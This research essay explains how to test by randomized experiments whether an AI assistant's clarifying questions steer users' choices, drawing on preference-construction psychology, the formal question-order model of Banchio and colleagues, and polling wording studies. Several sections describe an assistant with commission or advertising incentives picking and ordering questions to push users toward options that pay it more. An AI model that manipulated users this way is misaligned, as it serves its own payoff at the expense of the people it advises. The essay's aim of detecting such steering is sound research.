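# Experimental Designs for Detecting Whether an Assistant's Questions Steered a User

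## How an assistant's questions can affect a choice

AI assistants often ask a question or two before recommending something. Suppose someone asks for a restaurant for Friday evening. The assistant asks whether they prefer meat or fish, then whether they want somewhere elegant or informal, and they answer fish and informal. It lists three places, and they book the first, a small seafood grill. Martino Banchio, an economist writing for Bocconi University, describes nearly the same exchange and says it leaves people feeling that the assistant chose the restaurant. That feeling could be right or wrong, because without the question about fish, this person might have booked a steakhouse or the same grill.

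A clarifying question is a question an assistant asks about the user's needs or tastes before it recommends or acts. An assistant's question policy is the rule it uses to decide what to ask, and in what words and order, given the answers so far. The questions have steered a user if the user makes a different choice than they would have made under another policy or with no questions. Steering can be good for the user, as when a question about allergies leads someone allergic to seafood away from a seafood grill.

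### How assistants decide what to ask

People leave things out when they ask for help, and an assistant that guesses will sometimes guess badly. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, treat the decision to ask as a calculation of the value of information. In simplified form:

V = E[ max E(U | answer) ] − max E(U)

Here U is how well an outcome suits the user. The right-hand term is the expected U of the assistant's best choice given what it already knows. The left-hand term is the expected U of its best choice after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. Say the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to want fish or meat, and the right kind of restaurant is worth 10 to the user and the wrong kind 2. Guessing yields 6 on average and asking yields 10, so the question is worth 4. A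 question about parking is worth nothing if every candidate restaurant has parking.

The user's tastes are fixed in this calculation. An answer gives the assistant information about them, but the calculation has no term for the question changing them.

Training methods tend to share that assumption. Pranav M R and colleagues deleted some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs, then had a small language model question a simulated user who held the full description. The model's reward was the share of deleted details it recovered. With a patient simulated user, that share rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When the model couldn't ask questions, the trained and untrained versions performed about equally badly (13.6% and 14.8%), so the gain came from better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) did something similar with film tastes in *Asking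 Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*. They removed a written user profile piece by piece and trained a model to ask the questions that would rebuild it. A score for word overlap with the true profile rose from 0.40 to 0.68. In both cases the right answer exists before the conversation starts, and neither kind of training includes a user whose taste depends on the question.

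Other systems differ mainly in the details of how they decide what to ask. An older shopping system picks the yes-or-no question that comes closest to splitting the remaining probability in half. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) tested it on real people in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps several candidate profiles of the user, each with a probability, and prompts a model for the question that would best reveal the user's preferences. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to weigh accuracy against the number of questions it asks.

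Developers also make design decisions that users may never notice. Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained their model to go from general to specific, so it asks about genre and era early and about humor and atmosphere late. A prompt in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs the assistant to offer fixed levels, such as brief, moderate or detailed, so the user picks from a scale that someone else wrote.

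How much assistants ask depends heavily on the setting. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behavior as still scarce in practice. But *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated customers and found a median of 6.5 to 9.5 questions per conversation, depending on the model. One of the models, GPT-5.2, used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the customer had already said.

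Opening with a question also doesn't show what an assistant is for. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a model trained purely to persuade began roughly 80% of its first turns with questions about the other party's concerns and priorities, though nobody had instructed it to.

### Three routes from question to choice

Questions most obviously affect a choice through their answers, which the assistant uses to narrow the options. The user says fish, the assistant drops the steakhouses, and the user picks from what is left. Banchio worries that the assistant controls which options appear and in what order, even though the user makes the final decision, and that an assistant that earns money from advertising may have its own reasons for choosing its questions. Users' mistaken answers can also affect which options they see. Zou and colleagues had shoppers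 read a product description, then hid it and questioned them about it. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description. When the system acted on the shoppers' real answers, including the mistakes, they answered an average of 21 questions per product, compared with 11.4 for another group whose answers the system silently corrected.

A question can also change what the user wants. Someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a hiking boot, has no preference about it until an assistant brings it up. In a small study by Saracay and colleagues, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and faced questions about ten features. They could answer, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. These results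 show that people can produce a preference on the spot, but not whether they would have produced the same one after different examples.

Some questions affect a choice through both of these routes at once. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, asked 328 people which kind of question they would want at different points in a conversation. Participants favored questions about attributes early on and comparisons between specific items later. In one dialogue from the resulting dataset, the assistant asks what kinds of movies the user enjoys, asks them to pick between *What We Do in the Shadows* and *Jojo Rabbit*, and then recommends *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*. The second question collects information, but it also presents two films when the user had mentioned only one of them.

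Finally, an assistant's questions can affect how carefully a user checks its recommendations. A user who has answered five questions may trust the list more and read it less, or may read it with a clearer idea of what to look for. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment on how such questions affect the way people interact with an assistant. In simulations by Saracay and colleagues, GPT-5.2 included the right item of clothing in its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the simulated customer picked it only 56% of the time. For most of the models, this kind of gap arose mainly because the conversation had left the customer with no view on the features that distinguished the items. These customers are programs built to behave this way, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large the effect is in people.

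### Preferences formed while answering

The idea that a question can change what someone wants rests on a line of psychology much older than chatbots. Its best-known result is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced with pairs of simple bets. One pair looked like this:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
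- The long shot: a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of several such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

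If people already have a ranking of the bets in mind, they should put a higher price on the bet they chose. Yet 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 144 students never showed it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually not far enough, while a person choosing has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds.

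Careless answering doesn't explain this. In a later experiment, 14 students had lengthy instructions, reminders of their earlier answers, and real winnings at stake, and more than half the time they chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a student who chose one bet over another three times in a row but priced it at 400 points and the other at 550. Lichtenstein showed him that she could sell him the second bet for 550, swap it for the first, buy the first back for 401, and repeat this, gaining 149 points each time. He saw the problem but said he would still be happier playing the bet he had chosen, and that lowering the 550 to remove the inconsistency wouldn't be honest.

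In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review, Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering and do not simply report them. The effect isn't limited to gambling. In one study Slovic reviews, 67% of people choosing between two highway safety programs took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally good. Judging by those values, only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives.

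Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it may fit buying a first laptop better than ordering a regular coffee. Two teams of economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The students in 1971 chose first and named prices afterward, so the pricing cannot have influenced their choices. Their answers show that the two ways of asking give conflicting results. It takes a different experiment to find out whether an assistant that opens with "How much would you pay?" changes which laptop the person then picks.

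This idea is also stronger than the one in Saracay and colleagues' model, though they use the word "construct" too. Their simulated customer has a fixed target item from the start. The conversation determines which features the customer has views on, but never what those views are.

### What one conversation leaves out

In the restaurant transcript, the user said fish and booked the seafood grill. The transcript would be the same if they had planned to book the grill from the start. To say that the question steered them, we would need to know what they would have booked after a different question, but that conversation never took place. Asking them afterward wouldn't tell us either, since people can sincerely endorse two conflicting answers, as the student with the bets did.

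Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the choice a given user would make under a given question policy. Each user has one for every policy, and we only ever observe one of them. Here is an invented example in which, impossibly, we can see both:

| User | Choice if the assistant asks "meat or fish?" | Choice if it asks about budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | seafood grill | seafood grill |
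| Ben | seafood grill | steakhouse |
| Chloe | seafood grill | steakhouse |
| Dev | steakhouse | seafood grill |
| Elif | steakhouse | steakhouse |

The wording of the question changes what Ben, Chloe and Dev choose, but not what Ana and Elif choose. In reality, one cell in every row is blank because each user sees only one wording, and a researcher can't fill it in from the transcript.

Even a large set of transcripts is weak evidence by itself of whether a question changed a user's choice, because assistants fit their questions to what users have already said. For example, an assistant may ask about budget because a user has mentioned money. If the user then books a cheaper restaurant, they might have done so without the question.

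Random assignment gets around this. The experimenter assigns each user to a policy at random, and the users assigned to the same policy form an arm. Before they meet the policy, the arms differ only by chance in budget, appetite and everything else, so the choices in one arm can stand in for what people in the other arm would have chosen under that policy. The difference between the arms estimates the average effect. In the table, the grill gets 60% of the bookings under the first question and 40% under the second, so the average effect is 20 percentage points. An average effect can be much smaller than the share of people affected, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Here, three of the five people choose differently under the two questions, but Dev's change cancels one of the other two.

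Chance still affects the estimate, and a confidence interval shows how much. If each arm has 200 users, and 120 book the grill in one and 80 in the other, the estimate is again 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 30. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. With only 20 users per arm and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −10 to 50, and researchers could not rule out that the question made no difference on average.

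Pranav M R and colleagues used the same logic to test their trained model on people. Each of 76 participants did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, in random order, so everyone served as their own comparison. In each round, they tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. After adjusting for which picture people had, the difference was −2.27 (95% confidence interval −2.82 to −1.72), so changing the model clearly affected how many questions people answered. Because the target picture stayed available to participants throughout, the study could measure effort and accuracy but could not detect a change in what anyone wanted.

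## What it means for questions to steer a choice

In terms of potential outcomes, one question policy steers a user relative to another if the user would make different choices under the two. This definition leaves out what the user wanted beforehand, what the assistant's developers intended, and whether the user ends up better off. These matter, but researchers can study them separately once they know the choice changed.

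Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use a similar definition to measure how much power a platform has over the people who use it. They compare each person's current behavior with what that person would do if the platform switched to another system, and average the distance between the two over everyone. A platform's performative power is the largest average it could bring about:

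P = max over f of the average over users of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what u would do under system f. If the behavior is a single choice, and the distance is 1 when two choices differ and 0 when they match, the average distance is the share of users whom the switch to f steers.

An experiment can put limits on that share but can't measure it directly. Suppose 60% of users book the seafood grill after one question and 40% after another, and everyone else books the steakhouse. The choice of question must steer at least 20% of users to produce that difference, but it could steer all of them. If 60% of users would book the grill only after the first question and the other 40% only after the second, the experiment would produce the same two percentages.

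### Predicting, informing, persuading and manipulating

An assistant can predict a choice accurately without having any effect on it. Say an assistant guesses which restaurant each user will book and is right 88% of the time. It may have learned their tastes, or its questions may be leading them to the restaurants it guessed. Hardt and colleagues separate learning from steering with a simple identity:

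error after launch = error on old data + (error after launch − error on old data)

Suppose a company trains a new assistant on records of how people behaved with the previous one. The new assistant's guesses are wrong for 20% of those records, but only 12% of the time when the same people start using it. Learning from the records got the error rate to 20%, and the further drop of 8 points came from people behaving more predictably with the new assistant. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power has little to gain from changing people's behavior in this way. A company with more power may change it unintentionally. If it tries several sets of questions on its users and keeps whichever sells most, it will favor questions that change what people buy as well as questions that find out what they want.

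A question steers a user if it changes what they choose, whether or not it informs, persuades or manipulates them. Suppose an assistant sells hiking boots. "Will you be walking in mud? Deep treads grip better there" gives the user information. "Isn't it worth paying more for boots that last ten years?" is an argument. "Serious hikers avoid the cheap ones, but shall I show you them anyway?" plays on a fear of looking like a beginner. None of these questions steers a user who would have bought the same boots regardless. "What's your budget?" contains no information, argument or pressure, but it may still steer someone.

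Researchers distinguish persuasion from manipulation in different ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a belief or behavior, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping. Persuasion can work through reasons a person can weigh consciously, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits weaknesses in people's judgment.

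*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm. They would call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. They think manipulation probably requires that the person is unaware of the influence. It doesn't require lying. For example, someone can manipulate a friend into not flying by telling them about real recent crashes.

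The test of awareness is hard to apply to a clarifying question. A user who answers "fish" knows that the assistant asked about fish, but probably doesn't know that a question about budget would have led to another restaurant. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to how much a person must be unaware of before influence counts as covert. Interviewing users is unreliable because asking "did the assistant change your mind?" may itself prompt them to say yes. An experiment that randomizes the questions can show that "What's your budget?" changed what people bought, without anyone having to settle whether that was manipulation.

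### How the order of questions can decide the outcome

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) gives a formal model of Banchio's worry about restaurant recommendations. In the model, a user doesn't yet know what any of the options is worth to them. Each question divides the options into groups. The user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average, which the assistant then divides further. This continues until the user picks a group with only one option.

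Here is an example with a user called Nora and four restaurants:

| Restaurant | Description | Worth to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| A | informal seafood | 7 |
| B | informal steakhouse | 10 |
| C | elegant seafood | 5 |
| D | elegant steakhouse | 1 |

Suppose the assistant opens with "meat or fish?" The seafood restaurants, A and C, average 6, and the steakhouses, B and D, average 5.5. Nora says fish. When the assistant then asks "elegant or informal?", she says informal and gets A.

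Suppose the assistant asks the same two questions in the opposite order. The informal restaurants, A and B, average 8.5 and the elegant ones, C and D, average 3, so Nora says informal. When the assistant then asks "meat or fish?", she compares B at 10 with A at 7, says meat, and gets B.

Nora has the same tastes in both conversations and answers honestly in each, yet she says she wants fish in one and meat in the other. When the assistant asks about fish first, she ends up with a restaurant worth 3 points less to her.

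Banchio and colleagues also prove that the user never regrets an answer. In their sense of the word, Nora would regret an answer if every group in the next question were no better than some group she had turned down, and at least one were worse. Write v(S) for the average value of the group she picks and v(R) for the average value of any group she turns down. The proof has three steps:

1. Nora picks the group with the highest average, so v(S) ≥ v(R).
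2. The next question splits S into smaller groups. If we weight those groups by size, their averages must average out to v(S). So either they all equal v(S), or at least one of them is higher.
3. If they all equal v(S), none of them is worse than R. If one is higher than v(S), it is also higher than v(R). In both cases there is no regret.

When the assistant asks about fish first, Nora picks seafood, which averages 6, over steak, which averages 5.5. The next question offers her A at 7, which is better than the average she turned down. But she misses B, the restaurant she would have liked best, because she only saw it averaged with D. If a researcher later asked whether she regretted her choice, she would say no unless she had since found out about B.

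By the same reasoning, no series of questions can lead her to C or D. The average value of the groups she picks never falls as the conversation goes on, so her final restaurant must be worth at least the average of all four, which is 5.75. The assistant can lead her to either of the other two with a single question. For example, if it asks "A, or something else?", she compares 7 with an average of 5.33 for the rest and takes A.

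This limit protects users less as the number of options grows. Suppose the final choice is worth x and the user's favorite is worth m. With n options, the limit means that nx is at least the total value of all the options. If the user misses their favorite and no option has negative value, that total is at least x + m, so x is at least m/(n − 1). That is a third of the favorite's value with four options, but only about 2% with fifty.

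The assistant in the model has its own payoff from each option and doesn't know the user's values, which makes steering harder. Suppose it earns most from D, next most from A, and least from B. It opens with "D, or something else?" and Nora turns D down. The assistant can then no longer get her to choose A, because A, B and C average 7.33 and A is worth only 7 to her. She will end up with B whatever it asks next, although she would have chosen A if it had proposed A first. Banchio and colleagues show that any fixed plan of questions can fail badly like this with some user. In his article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares such a plan to a waiter who always starts by recommending the most expensive dish.

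The assistant gets its best guarantee by proposing an option at random, with higher probabilities for more profitable options. Its average payoff is then more than 1/(n − 1) of what it could have earned by knowing the user's tastes, whatever those tastes are. An assistant that randomized for this reason would also leave records that resemble those from a randomized experiment.

Two extensions of the model matter when designing a test. The first lets the user leave. If Nora knows of a place elsewhere worth 6.5 to her, she leaves when the assistant opens with "meat or fish?", because neither group averages that much, but stays if it opens with "elegant or informal?" An experiment that included only people who booked something would miss her. The second lets the assistant hide options. If Nora has never heard of the hidden restaurants and has nowhere else to go, the assistant doesn't need to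 ask anything, because it can show her only the restaurant that pays best.

All of these results depend on how Nora answers. She is myopic, so she picks the better group now without considering what the next question might offer. She also judges each group by its average. If she judged it by its best restaurant instead, she would always pick the group containing B, and the order of the questions would make no difference. A real person asked "meat or fish?" may well think of a particular steakhouse they love. Banchio and colleagues present the model as a theoretical exercise and report no data from people. They prove that questions can steer someone whose tastes never change, but finding out whether this happens in practice takes an experiment.

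### Steered compared with what?

Did the assistant steer Nora by asking about fish first? She got A, which is worth 7 to her. Whether that counts as steering, and whether it did her any good, depends on what else might have happened:

| Comparison | What Nora gets | Value to her | Effect of asking about fish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "elegant or informal?" first | B | 10 | 3 points worse |
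| Asking "A, or something else?" | A | 7 | none |
| No question and a blind pick | any of the four | 5.75 on average | 1.25 points better |
| Choosing with full knowledge of all four | B | 10 | 3 points worse |

A claim that questions steered a user is incomplete without a stated comparison. Depending on the comparison, someone could truthfully report that the assistant's questions helped Nora, harmed her or made no difference.

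Researchers also need to define what happens when the assistant asks no question. The blind pick in the table assumes that Nora knows nothing and chooses at random. In practice, a person who isn't asked anything still sees something, perhaps a list sorted by price, a single recommendation or an ordinary search page. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem for systems that recommend posts and videos. Without a given recommender, people might see random posts, posts in chronological order or a competitor's recommendations, or they might not use any platform at all. Each of these baselines gives a different estimate of how much the recommender changed people.

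A difference between how people were before and after the conversation isn't enough to show steering. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change without any manipulation, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news service corrects a false belief. They describe attempts to estimate "natural shifts", or how people would have changed without the system. That is a better comparison, but someone still has to decide what "without the system" means. The natural outcome also isn't necessarily good, since people left alone may drift toward views or habits they'd rather not have.

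The last row of the table uses what might be called Nora's considered view, the choice she would make with full information and time to think. A researcher can't observe this choice without creating those conditions, for instance by giving some randomly chosen users a full description of all four restaurants and a day to decide. Their choices would be potential outcomes under another treatment. This comparison is demanding and often matters most to the user, but it depends on how the researcher constructs it, including how the descriptions are written.

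### If preferences are constructed, is there anything to detect?

Nora has fixed values even though she doesn't know them at first. Many real users may have nothing of the kind. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that suggests an objection to the whole enterprise:

1. People often have no preference about an option until someone asks.
2. A question can steer people only by pulling them away from a preference they already had.
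3. So when people construct their preferences during the conversation, the questions can't steer them, and an experiment has nothing to detect.

Good evidence supports the first premise in some cases. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) told 146 students that their professor would give a 15-minute poetry reading the following week. They asked about half of the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if someone paid them $2. Then they announced that the reading would be free and asked who wanted an email with the time and place. Of the students who had considered paying, 35% wanted the email, compared with 8% of those who had considered being paid, a difference of 27 points (95% confidence interval roughly 15 to 40).

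Another experiment, with 81 students, made it unlikely that the question had worked as a hint that the event was good enough to pay for or bad enough that people had to be paid to attend. The professor first read aloud for about a minute so that everyone knew what to expect. The last digit of each student's social security number determined which question they answered. The form showed both questions and this rule, so students had little reason to think that their question reflected the quality of the reading. Afterward, 49% of those who had considered paying would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid.

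Preferences influenced by a question can still look orderly. In an earlier study that Ariely and colleagues describe, students first said whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Students with the lowest fifth of numbers offered $8.64 on average for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, and those with the highest fifth offered $27.91. Yet all the students offered more for a better bottle. Someone who saw only the offers would have taken the students for sensible buyers with settled tastes. So a user's consistent answers don't show that an assistant's opening question had no influence.

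Effects this large may not be typical. Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they reexamined how arbitrary starting prices affect what people would pay for common goods. That result concerns starting prices and doesn't bear on the poetry experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that any random number will triple what people pay for wine.

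The first premise also doesn't hold for every feature of a product. Saracay and colleagues divide features into ones people can judge right away (such as price), ones they need to see examples of, and ones they need explained. In their sweater study, gender was the only feature that fell into the same class for everyone. A question about necklines might reveal a preference one shopper already has but create one in another, so a researcher can't easily tell in advance which a question will do.

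The objection fails at its second premise. Few of the students can have decided before class how much money it was worth to them to hear their professor read Walt Whitman. The question still changed what they chose, as the comparison between the two groups showed. Steering requires only that a person would choose differently under two policies, which can be true of someone who had no preference when the conversation began.

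A formula that Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, take from earlier work by Tversky and Simonson makes the point more precise:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ·g(x, S)

V is how attractive option x is to a person in situation S. It has a part v that the person brings along and a part g that depends on the situation, and θ is the weight of the situation. Tversky and Simonson had the set of available options in mind, but S can include the questions as well. If an assistant asks one question instead of another, v(x) stays the same and drops out of the comparison:

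V(x, S₁) − V(x, S₂) = θ·[ g(x, S₁) − g(x, S₂) ]

A question's effect on how attractive an option is doesn't depend on v, which could be zero for every option. But v does affect whether the person chooses differently. Suppose someone prefers B to A by 3 points before the conversation, and a question makes A more attractive by 2. They still choose B. Someone with no prior preference will choose A after the same question. So if preferences are constructed, people should be easier to steer, and the steering should be easier to detect.

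### Which comparison matters

Suppose users choosing between two laptops are randomly assigned to one of two opening questions from an assistant. If 60% buy the cheaper laptop after "How much would you pay?" and 40% do after "What will you use it for?", the 20-point difference estimates the effect of asking the first question instead of the second. That holds under any theory of preference, but the theory affects which comparison is worth making and how to interpret the difference.

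Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, liken measuring a preference to architecture, which builds a set of values, rather than archaeology, which uncovers existing ones. On this account, the two questions led the laptop buyers to build different preferences, and neither group departed from a true one. Some questions are still better than others. Payne and colleagues list faults that can occur when people construct preferences and propose a "building code," guidelines for asking in ways that reduce those faults. The natural comparison is therefore between an assistant's usual questions and questions that follow the code. Payne and colleagues add that the code should depend on the purpose of asking, since a good way to predict what someone will buy may not be a good way to help them decide.

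In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) similarly describe asking about a preference as an intervention in how it forms, and they argue that AI systems in general are never neutral when they structure interaction. If they are right, people who are asked nothing can still serve as a comparison, but their choices don't show what people want when nothing influences them, because the list they choose from has shaped their preferences too.

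Other researchers think that people have stable preferences but need experience to discover them. The economist Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In his account, people tend to choose inconsistently when a kind of choice is new to them, and practice and feedback gradually bring their choices into line with their preferences. If this is right, the best comparison is with what people choose after some experience, such as several months with each laptop.

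On this view, the 20-point difference also shows that some people are making mistakes. If a person has one settled preference between the laptops but would choose a different one depending on which question they were asked, one of those choices is wrong for them. This is true of at least 20% of users, so the error rates under the two questions must add up to at least 20 percentage points. But the experiment doesn't show which question leads to more mistakes. The error rate might be 10% under each question, or 20% under one and zero under the other.

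Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that the way someone asks a question can shape the answer, but thinks researchers have overstated the effect. People find it hard to judge a feature in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparison is available, and experiments that exploit this will find large effects. He argues that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on context and matter most when they experience the thing itself. A shopper may have no idea whether they want a "medium" pillow and still know quickly whether they like sleeping on one. This is another reason to compare people's choices with their reactions after use.

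Kivetz and colleagues support Simonson but prefer to speak of dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate can have a disposition toward sweet food, which will show when the child first tastes chocolate and broccoli. They concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a disposition or the situation produced a particular choice. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, is more critical. It argues that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that preferences can be both constructed and stable. It also notes that construction can influence the experience itself. For example, an assistant that asks a lot of questions about battery life might leave a buyer more annoyed by a weak battery months later. The questions would then have partly shaped the buyer's later verdict too, so a researcher would need to compare verdicts between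 randomly assigned groups, as with the original choices.

Another approach is to judge influence by whether the user would endorse it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to affect them, and asking afterward whether they approve of a change. Kanwal and Tran likewise want changes in people's preferences to be ones they endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues note, however, that companies' interests may conflict with what users say they want, and that some of those wishes may be ethically unacceptable. The influence may also have caused the user's approval.

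Whether a user would endorse the order of the questions depends heavily on what she knows. Nora will be content if she hears only that she chose A over an average steakhouse, but she probably won't endorse the order if she also hears that a different one would have led her to B, which would have suited her better. For a real user, nobody knows what a different order would have led to, and an experiment can estimate only the average effect on people like her.

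Researchers need another comparison to judge the assistant by its aims. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to influence people if changing them is one way to increase its reward. An assistant that earns a commission on expensive laptops has an incentive to ask questions that make people want them. To test whether it acts on that incentive, researchers could randomly assign users to either the commissioned assistant or an otherwise identical one trained without commissions. If the commissioned assistant asks different questions and its users buy more expensive laptops, the commission has affected what people buy. A more direct sign of intent, which Carroll and colleagues also discuss, is whether a system adapts when its actions stop having the same influence. Researchers could change which questions lead people to expensive laptops, train the assistant further, and see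 whether it switches to the questions that now have that effect.

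## Randomizing the wording and order of questions

Pollsters have used random assignment to test their own questions since the 1940s. In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of the sample get different wordings of the same questions, or the same questions in a different order. For an assistant that helps people choose a laptop, the design has five steps:

1. Fix the options, so that both arms can buy the same laptops at the same prices.
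2. Write two variants of the conversation that differ in one respect, such as a single word or the order of two questions.
3. Assign each user to a variant at random before the first question, and keep them on it if they come back later.
4. Record what everyone in each arm ends up choosing, including people who leave without buying anything.
5. Compare the share of each arm that chose each laptop, with a confidence interval for the difference.

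Many experiments on question wording measure only people's answers, which isn't enough to show steering. Suppose 70% of users say yes to "Do you want a light laptop?" and 50% say yes to "Do you want to rule out heavy laptops?", but 40% of each group buys the lightest model. The wording changed people's answers by 20 percentage points but made no difference on average to what they bought. Conversely, people may give the same answers about weight and price in either order, but buy a different laptop because of whether they thought about weight or price last.

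Researchers also need to check what each user saw, and users' memories are unreliable evidence of that. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI before they talked to it. Of the 509 people who saw no label, 29.5% later said they had seen one. The researchers also searched the transcripts for differences in the chatbot's behavior between arms. An assistant built on a language model may rephrase a scripted question, so a test of wording also requires checking the transcripts.

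### Forbidding and not allowing

Donald Rugg published the classic wording experiment in 1941. Half of a sample of Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half were asked whether it should forbid them. If forbidding something is the same as not allowing it, the two halves should have been about equally opposed, but 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the asymmetry again in their own experiments in the 1970s, which they reported in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). The usual explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like approval, so people without strong views resist both.

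The gap between "not allow" and "forbid" depends on the topic. *Forbid Or Allow?* (Frankovic, CBS News) gives two examples from a 1989 American survey. For marriage between black and white people, 32% would not allow it and 19% would forbid it. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 35% and 34%. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) found that two other wording effects appeared in split-ballot experiments in both 1974 and 1982. Adding a "don't know" option changed the answers, and so did turning a question into a statement to agree or disagree with.

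People who want a recommendation may respond differently from people who answer a poll as a favor. Some of the best evidence comes from voting advice tools, which ask users for their opinions on policies and then show which parties agree with them most. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, randomized the wording of statements in a live tool before the 2014 municipal elections in Utrecht. For example, some users saw a statement that the most polluting cars should be allowed in the city center, and others saw a statement that they should be banned.

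The analysis covered 31,112 users. On a five-point scale, their average attitude toward the thing in question was 3.03 when the statement used a positive verb such as "allow" and 3.08 when it used a negative one such as "ban", a difference equivalent to one user in 20 moving by one point. Adding "not" to a statement made a difference of only 0.02. The effect of negative verbs was about six times as large among users with the least education and political interest as among those with the most. Holleman and colleagues also report that the effect ranges from −0.59 to +0.69 points for most questions. But they appear to have calculated that range from how much average answers differ between questions, so the wording effect itself may vary less.

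In the same experiment, *Voting wiser* (van de Pol, 2016) tested the effect of the headings above the statements. A statement about parking charges appeared under "Nature and environment" for some users and "Mobility" for others. The heading made a statistically significant difference for 5 of 17 statements, and the largest difference was 0.085 points. With 17 tests, some differences may appear by chance. Under a strict correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 17, only two of the five remain significant, and one of those was opposite to van de Pol's prediction.

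Rugg's 21-point gap is a poor guide to how much an assistant's wording will matter. Holleman and colleagues suggest that users of a voting tool think harder because they want good advice, though the five-point scale may also have reduced the effect. Neither analysis measured whether the wording changed the advice or anyone's vote. Small changes in answers can still matter when several options match almost equally well. *Measuring Congruence Between Voters and Parties in Online Surveys* reports another voting-tool experiment, in which minor rewording sometimes changed the measured match between voters and parties by a relatively large amount.

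Wording can also affect how people respond to information they get later. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments with 655 people in total. Participants answered a question about either forbidding or allowing something, such as barbecues in public parks, and then read arguments on both sides. Those who had considered forbidding it moved further from their original opinion than those who had considered allowing it. If shopping works the same way, users may react differently to the same reviews depending on whether the assistant first asked which brands they liked or which they wanted to rule out.

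### When two wordings ask the same thing

Rugg's result is surprising only because "forbid" and "not allow" seem to mean the same thing. By one common logical standard, two wordings are equivalent if nobody could consistently accept one and reject the other. Some wordings that pollsters compare don't meet this standard. CBS News and *The New York Times* asked half of a sample whether "the result of the war" in Iraq was worth the costs, and the other half whether "removing Saddam Hussein from power" was. Early in the war, more people said yes to the question about Saddam Hussein. Someone could consistently think that his removal was worth the costs but the overall result wasn't.

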